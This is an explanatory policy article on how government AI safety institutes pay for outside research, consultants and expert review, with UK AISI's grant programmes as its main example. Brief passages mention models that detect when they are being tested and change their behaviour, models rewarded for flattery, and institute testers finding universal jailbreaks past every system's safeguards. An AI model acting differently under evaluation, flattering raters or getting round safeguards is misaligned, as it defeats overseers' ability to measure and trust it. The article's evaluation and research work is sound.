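# How government AI safety bodies fund university research, consultants and expert review

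## Government AI safety bodies and how they pay for outside expertise

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, usually without the power to enforce rules. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments have since copied the idea. The work requires software engineers, virologists, chemists, psychologists and statisticians, and no institute employs all of these, so governments pay outsiders. They fund university research, hire consultants, or pay specialists to review other people's findings. The choice affects who controls the research question, the data and the conclusion.

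### Institutes and regulators

An AI safety institute lacks a regulator's legal powers to demand information from companies, set conditions on products and punish firms that break the rules. It relies on its scientific reputation and on agreements that companies choose to sign. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, cannot fine a developer that declines to hand over a model. It describes itself as a research organisation inside a government department, with a mission to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

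Both kinds of body lack some of the expertise they need because the subject is so broad. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists tasks for the American institute that cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden backdoors in foreign systems, foreign influence and the drafting of voluntary standards. Even an agency with many specialists in those fields could lack the one it needed in a given month. A regulator also has to worry that a company may contest its findings in court. The European Union's AI Act therefore lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf.

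### The main bodies in late 2026

UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than a hundred technical staff. It tests models, researches safeguards and gives grants.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which most people still know as US CAISI. By October 2026 NIST's page gave it a third name, because the federal government had started to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. US CAISI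 works through voluntary agreements and cannot itself compel a developer, though it has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. Its place in government is unsettled. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason.

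The EU AI Office is the exception among these bodies because it is part of the European Commission and helps enforce the AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The bodies in Canada, Japan, Singapore, India and Australia cannot compel developers to do anything. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian AISI), set up in November 2024, is in the federal industry department and supports research there and outside government. Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University. India announced an institute in January 2025 that works as a hub, with projects spread among universities and other partners. Australia announced one in November 2025, to open within its industry department in early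 2026.

### Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

The ways of paying for outside work differ in who sets the research question, who owns the result, who may publish it, and who bears the loss if the work fails.

American law defines contracts, grants and cooperative agreements most clearly, in the U.S. Code chapter *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021). An agency must use a contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government". It must use a grant when its principal purpose is to transfer something of value to the recipient for a public purpose that a law authorises, and it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If the purpose is the same but the agency expects to be substantially involved, it must use a cooperative agreement.

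An agency must decide whom the work is for and, if the work is not for the agency itself, how closely its own staff will take part. The chapter does not define "substantial involvement", so agencies must judge what counts. An annual progress report would hardly count, but weekly design meetings with agency scientists probably would. An agency may choose a contract whenever it decides that one is appropriate in a particular case, but it may not treat a purchase as a grant.

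Britain has no separate category for cooperative agreements. The UK government's *Government Grants Definitions* (2017) defines a general grant as a sum awarded in the expectation that the recipient will use it for an agreed purpose. That purpose may be as narrow as fitting a smoke alarm in an old person's house or as broad as promoting fire safety among old people. The *Procurement Act 2023* defines a public contract as one for the supply of goods, services or works "for pecuniary interest" and above a set value. The UK government's *Guidance on Covered Procurement* explains that the quoted phrase is meant to include deals made with profit in mind and exclude support that only covers costs.

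The Scottish Government's *Grant funding and procured goods and services contracts* provides the most usable test for choosing between a grant and a contract. Officials should imagine that the project stops halfway and consider whether the authority would need to pay someone else to finish it. If it would, that suggests a contract, because a grant funder wants the project finished but doesn't need it to be. Officials should also consider what remedy they would want. Taking the money back fits a grant, while going to court to force completion points to a contract.

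Treating a contract as a grant can be expensive. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins warns of tax bills, subsidy problems and legal challenges where an authority fails to recognise a public contract and awards it without following the procurement rules. Value added tax is not payable on grants but usually is on contracts, so at the standard British rate of 20% it can add £40,000 to a £200,000 study. Whether an agreement is a grant or a contract depends on its substance rather than its title: whether the money does more than reimburse costs, who benefits, and what happens on failure.

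British grants have become more like contracts, which the firm thinks has blurred the distinction. Under the UK government's *Guidance for General Grants* (2025), every agreement should include indicative milestones, financial reporting and clauses for suspending payment or recovering money, unless officials can justify leaving them out. UK AISI follows this pattern. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, applicants propose research within the institute's remit, and a "research sponsor" from the institute helps shortlisted applicants refine their plans. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on milestones. Recipients also attend regular progress meetings and may work alongside the institute's experts. An American agency might well have to classify such an arrangement as a cooperative agreement. Under the AI Security Institute's *Example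 of DSIT AISI Grant Funding Agreement*, the recipient must also secure repayment on request, even of money it has passed on to partners.

Grant holders keep a good deal of freedom over their results. The British guidance allows research grants to pay for publishing and publicising findings, but not for paid lobbying unless the grant specifically calls for it. In the United States, the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 generally lets universities keep title to inventions they make with federal money, while the government gets a licence to use them. A contract can be much more restrictive, giving the buyer ownership of the data and the report and the right to approve anything the contractor wants to publish.

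### Shared research, borrowed staff and access

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) lets a US federal laboratory and an outside partner work on a joint plan. The laboratory can contribute staff, facilities and equipment but cannot pay the partner, though the partner may pay NIST, according to NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) page. In March 2026 US CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data that its owner does not want to reveal. They plan to study how an evaluator can test a model when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

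Under NIST's template *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), the agency and its partner each own what their own employees invent, share ownership of joint inventions, and may both use the data they produce. Before either side publishes, the other has thirty days to check the draft for trade secrets and unprotected patentable material, but it has no general veto. However, proprietary information includes data that the partner alone creates, in its own facilities and at its own expense, and NIST may not normally release such information without the partner's written consent. Control over publication can therefore depend on where the data are produced. Both sides promise only reasonable efforts, and neither gives any warranty. Either can leave on thirty days' notice, so a company could withdraw if it disliked the early results.

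NIST's *Agreement Authorities* also lists simpler agreements than CRADAs, including non-disclosure agreements and a research collaboration agreement. Under the research collaboration agreement, universities or companies exchange materials and results with no outside funding and no licence options.

In a secondment, a university lecturer temporarily joins the institute, usually for a year or two, to work on its questions under its security rules. The institute gets the lecturer's full attention, but the university department has to find someone else to teach. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows an initial secondment of up to two years, and the university can remain the employer if both sides agree. The institute normally controls what the lecturer publishes about the work.

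Serving on a paid expert panel takes days, whereas a secondment lasts years. The agency chooses the questions and usually the members, and pays them a fee for their advice. US agencies that seek collective advice from outsiders must often follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires balanced membership and, with exceptions, open meetings.

Governments and companies can also give access in place of cash. UK AISI may add computing power to a grant, case by case. Developers give institutes access to their models. In May 2026, US CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. For some research, this access is worth more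 than money because researchers can't use a grant to buy an unreleased model.

The table gives the usual position for each instrument. Any individual agreement can depart from it.

| Instrument | Who sets the question | Who owns the result | Who may publish | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The researcher, within the funder's priorities | Usually the recipient | The recipient | The funder, if honest research finds nothing; the recipient, if it misuses the money |
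| Cooperative agreement | The researcher and the agency together | Usually the recipient | Usually the recipient, sometimes after agency comment | Mostly the agency |
| Contract | The government | Whoever the contract names, often the government | Often only the government, or the contractor with its consent | The contractor for missing or late delivery; the government for a badly chosen question |
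| CRADA | Both sides, in a joint plan | Each side owns its employees' inventions; both may use the data | Either side, after a thirty-day review | Each side, for its own costs |
| Secondment | The host institute | Usually the host | The secondee, with the host's clearance | The host |
| Paid expert panel | The agency | Usually the agency | The agency; members if their terms allow | The agency that acts on the advice |
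| Compute or model access | The researcher, within the terms of access | Usually the researcher; the provider keeps the model | The researcher, subject to confidentiality terms | The researcher for lost time; the provider for leaks |

### The three steps of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. Outsourcing one can involve several different jobs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft released for comment in January 2026, gives guidance on tests that a computer runs against a fixed set of tasks. It divides its advice into defining the objective and selecting the benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Other kinds of test can be divided in roughly the same way, into developing the test, collecting the evidence, and judging it.

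The steps need different people. Developing a test of biological knowledge takes biologists who know which tasks are actually hard. Collecting evidence takes access to the model, plus computers or a laboratory and staff to run it. Judging the evidence takes statistical skill and a view about what level of ability is dangerous, preferably from someone with no stake in the result. One organisation can do all three, or an institute can write the test itself, pay a contractor to run it and ask a panel to interpret the results. Under American law, an agency may use different funding instruments for different parts of a project that several programmes or appropriations jointly finance.

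### One test under three arrangements

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model helps a novice with laboratory work. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from a model "uplift". The methods for measuring it are still in draft, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 2027. In this invented example, sixty adults with no training in biology attempt a set of harmless bench tasks over six weeks. Thirty have the model and thirty have only a search engine. Fifteen people in the model group succeed, compared with nine in the search engine group.

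That is 50% against 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 24 points either way, so the result is consistent with a large effect or none. Halving the margin would take about four times as many people. The next step depends on how the institute paid.

Under a grant, a university team proposes the study and chooses the tasks. If the first round's margin of error is wide, the team can ask to spend the remaining money on more participants, or it can redesign the tasks if it finds that most failures came from poor pipetting. It owns the data and will publish the results, including the fact that the first round was inconclusive. The institute hears about progress in meetings but cannot require a conclusion by the end of the month. On UK AISI's published timetable, an application could also take about ten weeks to reach a funding decision, and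 the developer may have released the model by then.

A contract begins with a specification. If an institute orders a six-week study with sixty participants and a set list of tasks, and the contractor delivers only forty participants, the institute can withhold payment or claim damages. If the contractor delivers sixty but that proves too few, the mistake is the institute's, and adding participants means a new price. However, the institute has the raw records, so it can keep them secret if they reveal something hazardous and can give them to its own statisticians the same day.

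An expert panel reviews existing evidence rather than recruiting novices for a new study. For example, five specialists read a study that the developer or a university has already run. Within two weeks, they might report that the margin of error is too wide for any conclusion and that the bench tasks omit the steps where beginners actually fail. That could save ministers from a bad decision in either direction, but it would still leave them without an answer because the panel produces no new evidence.

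The legal tests fit the example quite well. If officials need the result to decide whether to warn the government about this model, they are buying a service and should use a contract. If they want better methods that anyone can use to measure uplift, a grant is the natural choice, even though the participants and lab benches could be the same.

People who work on AI policy disagree about who should do the work. Some want government scientists to run evaluations themselves, with their own access to models and confidential information. Others would put more of the money into university grants, so that researchers can pursue questions officials haven't thought to ask, or into lasting joint centres where academics and officials share staff and equipment. An argument for specialist contractors is that they can assemble a team for a defined job and disband it afterwards. Another option is to leave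 the testing to whoever is best placed to do it and have independent experts review the results. Supporters of any of these approaches may also want AI companies to pay, in which case they must explain how an examiner can stay independent of a company that funds it.

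## The case for doing evaluations inside government

One argument for having a government's own scientists do the testing is independence. Unlike a civil servant, an evaluator whom the developer chose and paid might lose next year's contract for reporting that a model is dangerous, and even an honest evaluator has to consider that risk.

Government scientists can also use classified information. A good test of whether a model could help someone attack the electricity grid, for example, would draw on weaknesses that the intelligence services know about and the public does not. Officials could hardly share those with a university department. In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science agencies work closely with UK AISI, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A contractor with security clearance could see some of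 the same material, so this is more of an advantage over universities than over defence firms.

Some test results are dangerous in themselves, such as a working cyberattack written by the model being tested, and the fewer organisations that hold a copy the better. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) also worry, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, that test material could leak into the training data of later models, which might then do well on the test simply because they had seen it.

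Officials also answer to elected politicians, at least in principle. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, promised in 2025 to keep both Houses of Parliament informed of UK AISI's work. But on 7 September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, that it had asked for a meeting in July and had not received confirmation until that week. Still, the committee had a named official to complain to and a minister responsible for him, which it would not have had with a private laboratory.

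### Nine auditing regimes

Most industries use a mix of public and private inspection, and Stein and colleagues tried to find out what determines the mix. They started from sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, kept those with especially fast innovation as measured by patents, and picked typical products or security systems within them. Eight of their nine cases are American: civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's regulation of large online platforms.

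They scored each case as low, medium or high on a set of factors, with a rough proxy for each. Four of the factors make up what they call criticality:

- potential harm to outsiders, which they took from national risk registers;
- uncertainty of risk, for which they used the length of the technical standards and the share still in draft;
- cost of verification, which they judged by how invasive the inspections are;
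- sensitivity of information, which they took from government secrecy classifications.

The other factors are public attention, the rarity of the skills and market concentration. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. They assumed six developers of advanced AI, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. That gives 2 × 625 + 4 × 156.25 = 1,875, compared with 1,500 for nuclear power and 557 for radio equipment.

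They then ranked the regimes by how much public bodies take part in developing the audit, collecting evidence, judging it and checking the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market.

From this pattern they drew a three-step procedure for deciding who should audit what. Officials first consider criticality. If the harm could be severe, the risk is poorly understood, the information is sensitive or the company's claims are expensive to check, they need an auditor independent of the company, either a public body or someone a public body appoints. Next they consider efficiency, which depends on who has or could build the staff, skills and access, and on how many audits there will be. A small public team can examine a few products closely, but not thousands. Finally, they choose the type of auditor that fits.

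When applied to AI, the procedure has government scientists take part directly in tests that bear on national security, involve sensitive information, or require access to the model's internals. Private firms could audit a developer's management and much of its security. Under a public body's supervision, they could also run standard benchmarks, which require only the model's inputs and outputs.

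### Nuclear plants and radio devices

Two of the nine cases show how differently the same factors can come out.

| | Nuclear cybersecurity | Radio devices |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm | High | Low |
| Uncertainty of risk | Medium | Low |
| Cost of verification | Medium | Medium |
| Sensitivity of information | High | Low |
| Market concentration | High | Low |
| Who collects the evidence | The regulator and the plant's own staff | Private auditors |
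| Who judges it | The regulator | Private auditors, whom the regulator oversees |

A plan of a nuclear plant's computer network would help an attacker, and a successful attack could be catastrophic. The United States also has fewer than sixty such plants, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can inspect them itself. By contrast, a badly made wireless router might interfere with the neighbours' reception. Manufacturers release far more of these devices than the Federal Communications Commission could test, so it leaves the testing to private auditors and checks the auditors. Verification takes about the same effort in both cases, so that effort cannot explain why one agency inspects directly and the other relies on auditors.

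Whether advanced AI is more like a nuclear plant or a router depends on how dangerous one thinks it is. On a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all the factors, nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66, aircraft certification 2.43, financial securities 1.5 and radio devices 1.43. Stein and colleagues gave advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86, from close to the score for financial securities to above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thought the risks modest could therefore follow the same three steps and send most of the work to private firms.

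Their staffing estimate needs similar care. They expect that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. They counted the people who do comparable work at American agencies and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion. The 1,800 people in aviation became 600 to 900, and the 40 in nuclear cybersecurity became 1,250 to 2,000. Revenue is a poor guide, as they acknowledge, because a developer that doubles its sales of one model does not need a second examination of it. Their estimate that investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen people is easier to believe. An institute that covered five threats might need sixty people to examine one developer's model.

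The study also compares who does the auditing without measuring how well they do it. Following governance theory, Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime works when the auditor suits the conditions. Nine cases cannot show that criticality causes public involvement, and an agency's duties also depend heavily on history and politics. One of the nine regimes had already failed badly despite heavy public involvement.

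### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft, but American law lets the agency delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who stay on the company's payroll while they act for the government.

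By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge for themselves whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of safety concerns and had not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

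The FAA had a sensible reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the agency could not have hired enough people to match them. But it delegated so much that it lost the knowledge it needed to decide what was safe to delegate. This is probably the best argument for keeping some testing in-house even where outsiders could do it more cheaply, because officials who never run tests gradually lose the ability to judge their quality.

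The inquiries also give reasons to doubt government evaluation. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. Congress responded in December 2020 by tightening the FAA's control over delegation, but did not end the practice. The FAA could also ground an aircraft, whereas most AI safety institutes that found a comparable fault could only tell the developer and their own ministers.

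### What UK AISI gets from its own staff

UK AISI is the main working example of in-house evaluation. It has a hundred or more technical staff, which is near the bottom of the range that Stein and colleagues suggest for much larger jurisdictions. In 2025 its funding was about £66 million a year. That year it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, combining ordinary civil service pay with a "technical talent allowance" that could double the salary at the senior end.

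In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's model Mythos was substantially more capable at offensive cyber work than any model it had tested before (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). That month, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming able to do work that had once required rare expertise. The institute could make the comparison because it had tested the earlier models too. It also did not need to draw up a contract or wait for a grant decision.

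Repeated testing can also reveal trends. The AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. It found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is roughly how long officials have to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, while its developer can still restrict access, before it appears in an open model that nobody can recall.

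The institute's work on safeguards has also been useful to companies. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute deliberately made no policy recommendations in that report, leaving policy decisions to ministers.

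The AI Security Institute has since given ministers a much blunter warning. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

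Neither of the passages that Burnham read out deals with the institute's own staff or money. The Budget provided another £500 million, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), but that sum covers the testing of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so UK AISI's share is unclear. Burnham also gave the institute more to do. He offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries, and he wants it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

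US CAISI has a similarly long list of tasks and much less money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, less than an eighth of UK AISI's annual funding a year later. CAISI can borrow specialists from other agencies, including the Energy Department's national laboratories, so the two bodies differ less in working capacity than in budget. But losing the three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would be a significant loss for such a small body.

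### Pay, hiring and departures

AI companies and philanthropists can both outbid any government for the people who do this work. Geoffrey Irving worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain before he became UK AISI's chief scientist. He then co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its founding researchers came from the institute's alignment team, which had run a £30 million grant programme, and from Timaeus, a research group. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

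Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The base grant alone is more than UK AISI's annual funding in 2025, though it presumably has to last several years. Testers leave UK AISI too. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had worked at UK AISI, mostly testing models before their release.

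Irving's career also suggests that salary is not all that attracts people like him, since he had worked in industry before he joined the government and left for a non-profit, Resolution, rather than an AI company. A government can offer early access to unreleased models and a direct line to ministers, which most employers can't. The government can also read whatever Resolution publishes, but this only partly makes up for losing him, because Resolution does alignment research and has no duty to test upcoming models for ministers. A few well-known departures do not establish a turnover rate, but when several members of one team leave together, they take a good deal of unwritten knowledge with them.

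The objection that governments hire slowly is harder to answer. An institute that needs four virologists in March and none in June would be foolish to hire them all permanently, and Stein and colleagues themselves rate public bodies as inflexible. They suggest that these bodies keep some spare capacity and a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies whom they can appoint quickly under agreements made in advance. This is sensible, but it means that an in-house institute still needs outsiders.

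### One institution and its ministers

A country with only one institute has a single point of failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for a range of private auditors, partly so that nobody has to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. Having several evaluators is especially useful for AI, because recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model that has learned to recognise one institute's tests might not recognise another's.

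Private auditors do not remove the need for expertise in government. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, with the government giving final approval to the standards, so somebody in government has to know enough to judge them. Oversight assumes that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee (Rost 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*), and the FAA could not do this for MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX.

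Ministers can change an institute's purpose as well as its budget. When the British government renamed UK AISI in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory marked a turn towards military and security uses of AI, according to the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. People who worry about AI in hiring or policing could reasonably feel that this public testing body no longer served their interests.

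The AI Security Institute has survived a change of governing party. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up, and Burnham, a Labour prime minister, gave Sunak credit for it and called it "a global asset". In September 2026 Jade Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This brings the institute closer to ministers, which probably helps its findings reach people who can act on them. It also makes it harder for the institute to publish something that ministers would prefer not to hear. Parliament could protect the institute's independence by giving it a statutory remit and its director a fixed term, as it has done for some other watchdogs.

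### Access to the models

Even good staff can do little without a model to test. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The same month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test either company's new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined, and UK AISI had no power to require access.

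A university or contractor would have to ask the same companies for access, so moving the work out of government would not solve this problem. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about it. Stein and colleagues recommend that regulators guarantee access. In a letter published by the UK Parliament in September 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or were considering statutory requirements. A law guaranteeing access would considerably strengthen the case for in-house testing, because officials could demand access to a model themselves, while grant holders and contractors would still need permission from officials or the developer.

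## The case for research grants to universities

Researchers can study many of the open questions in AI safety without access to an unreleased model. There is not yet a reliable way to make an AI system do what people intend once it is more capable than the people checking it, and nobody knows which discipline a solution would come from. A government can use grants to fund sixty largely independent research groups, whereas twenty scientists on its own staff would share an office, read the same papers and probably pursue only a handful of ideas.

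Some invented numbers illustrate the advantage of funding many groups. Suppose each approach has a 3% chance of producing something important. An in-house team that tries five has about a 14% chance of at least one success, while sixty groups that try one each have about an 84% chance. The second figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the attempts are independent, and groups that answer the same call for proposals will share some mistakes. But even if the sixty grants amounted to only twenty independent attempts, the chance would be about 46%.

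Universities also employ specialists, such as philosophers who study choice, whom UK AISI may well need for a year but would struggle to justify hiring permanently. The projects listed in UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* include a Nottingham study of how organisations can investigate and learn from AI incidents, and an Ulster University project on AI agents in judicial decisions. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are working on hard choices. Chang has long argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. A system that recognised such cases might hand the decision to a person instead of picking whichever option scored slightly higher.

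Grant holders can normally publish, so outside researchers can check their work, although hazardous findings and companies' secrets limit this whoever does the research. Another group can rerun an experiment and discover that the effect depended on one model or one choice of wording. But UK AISI's rules do little to encourage such checking. Under the criteria for its largest programme, in *How to apply*, work should be original and go "beyond incremental improvements", so a proposal to repeat somebody else's experiment would presumably score badly.

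Finally, grants train people. A junior researcher funded to work on AI safety may later join an institute, a regulator or a company, and UK AISI loses enough staff to other employers to benefit from a larger pool of candidates. The effect is probably smaller than supporters hope, because projects in UK AISI's largest programme last one year by default and a British doctorate takes three or four. Most of the money will therefore give experience to researchers who are already trained.

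### UK AISI's three programmes

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Who could apply | Universities, businesses and non-profits | Universities and non-profits | Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams |
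| Who assessed proposals | Outside reviewers and a panel, with the final choice left to UK AISI | UK AISI, in two stages | UK AISI, then expert reviewers and a moderation board |

The Systemic Safety Grants fund research into what happens when hospitals, banks and transport operators come to depend on AI. UK AISI ran the competition with two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. According to the notice *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme*, the programme covered areas where AI might be in use within two to five years, and applicants had six weeks to apply, until 26 November 2024. Over 300 applied, 82 were shortlisted and 20 won grants, a success rate of under 7%. Even if every project received the maximum grant, the total would be only £4 million.

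The Challenge Fund concentrated on security questions such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI and ways of getting round a model's safeguards. It was distinctive in letting researchers apply when they were ready. Applicants sent a short expression of interest, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) aimed to reply within two to four weeks. Those who got through then spent about two weeks writing a full proposal with their research sponsor, and AISI promised a decision within another four weeks.

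The Alignment Project is much bigger. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 for a second stage, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About one in eight applications was therefore shortlisted, and 59% of those won a grant, so the overall success rate was at most 7.5%.

The fund began with £15 million and grew to £27 million, which makes the average award about £450,000. A postdoctoral researcher at a British university costs very roughly £100,000 a year with overheads, so the average award would pay for a team of four for a year. The average would be lower if UK AISI kept some of the money back. In February 2026 it described the £27 million as the total available, but it has since written that the first round awarded all of it.

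Some of that money came from outside the British government. The backers that UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists are:

- public bodies: the Canadian AISI, its Australian counterpart, UKRI, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research;
- companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic;
- research organisations, philanthropies and investors: the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

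OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million, and gifts of that size raise a question about independence that applies to all industry funding.

Besides cash, the project offers successful teams cloud computing and credits for running commercial models, which a university laboratory could rarely afford at the scale it needs. UK AISI's alignment researchers also offer advice throughout. This could be especially useful to mathematicians who have never worked on AI, whom the programme explicitly invited to apply.

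### Economists, physicists and statisticians

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who work on mechanism design, the theory of setting rules so that people with private information and their own interests still produce a good outcome. In a second-price auction, the textbook example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. An AI system that knows more than its overseer poses a similar problem, because the overseer has to rely on answers that are hard to check.

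The two economists and their colleagues want to design rules for that relationship. They will also study what they call memory design. A developer can wipe an AI system's memory, which a court cannot do with a human witness. An overseer could use this, for instance, to ask the system the same question twice and compare the answers.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and find out whether the added predictability lets researchers steer training away from misaligned solutions. Predictability may not give them that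 control, but finding this out would still be informative.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford projects that are closer to pure theory. Benjamin Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a second team, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, that is studying what data an AI agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people sometimes rate flattery highly.

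It is too early to judge any of this. A one-year project that started in March 2026 has several months left, and UK AISI describes plans rather than findings. The twenty Systemic Safety projects would be a better test of what small grants achieve, since they had about a year each and were under way by June 2025, so they should mostly have finished. They would be especially useful if UK AISI published what each team found and which findings its own staff used.

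### How far AI moves during a grant round

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed to applications on 10 September. UK AISI planned to decide between 5 and 19 November. It announced the awards on 19 February 2026, 204 days after opening and three months after the last planned date. Applicants may have heard the results before the public announcement.

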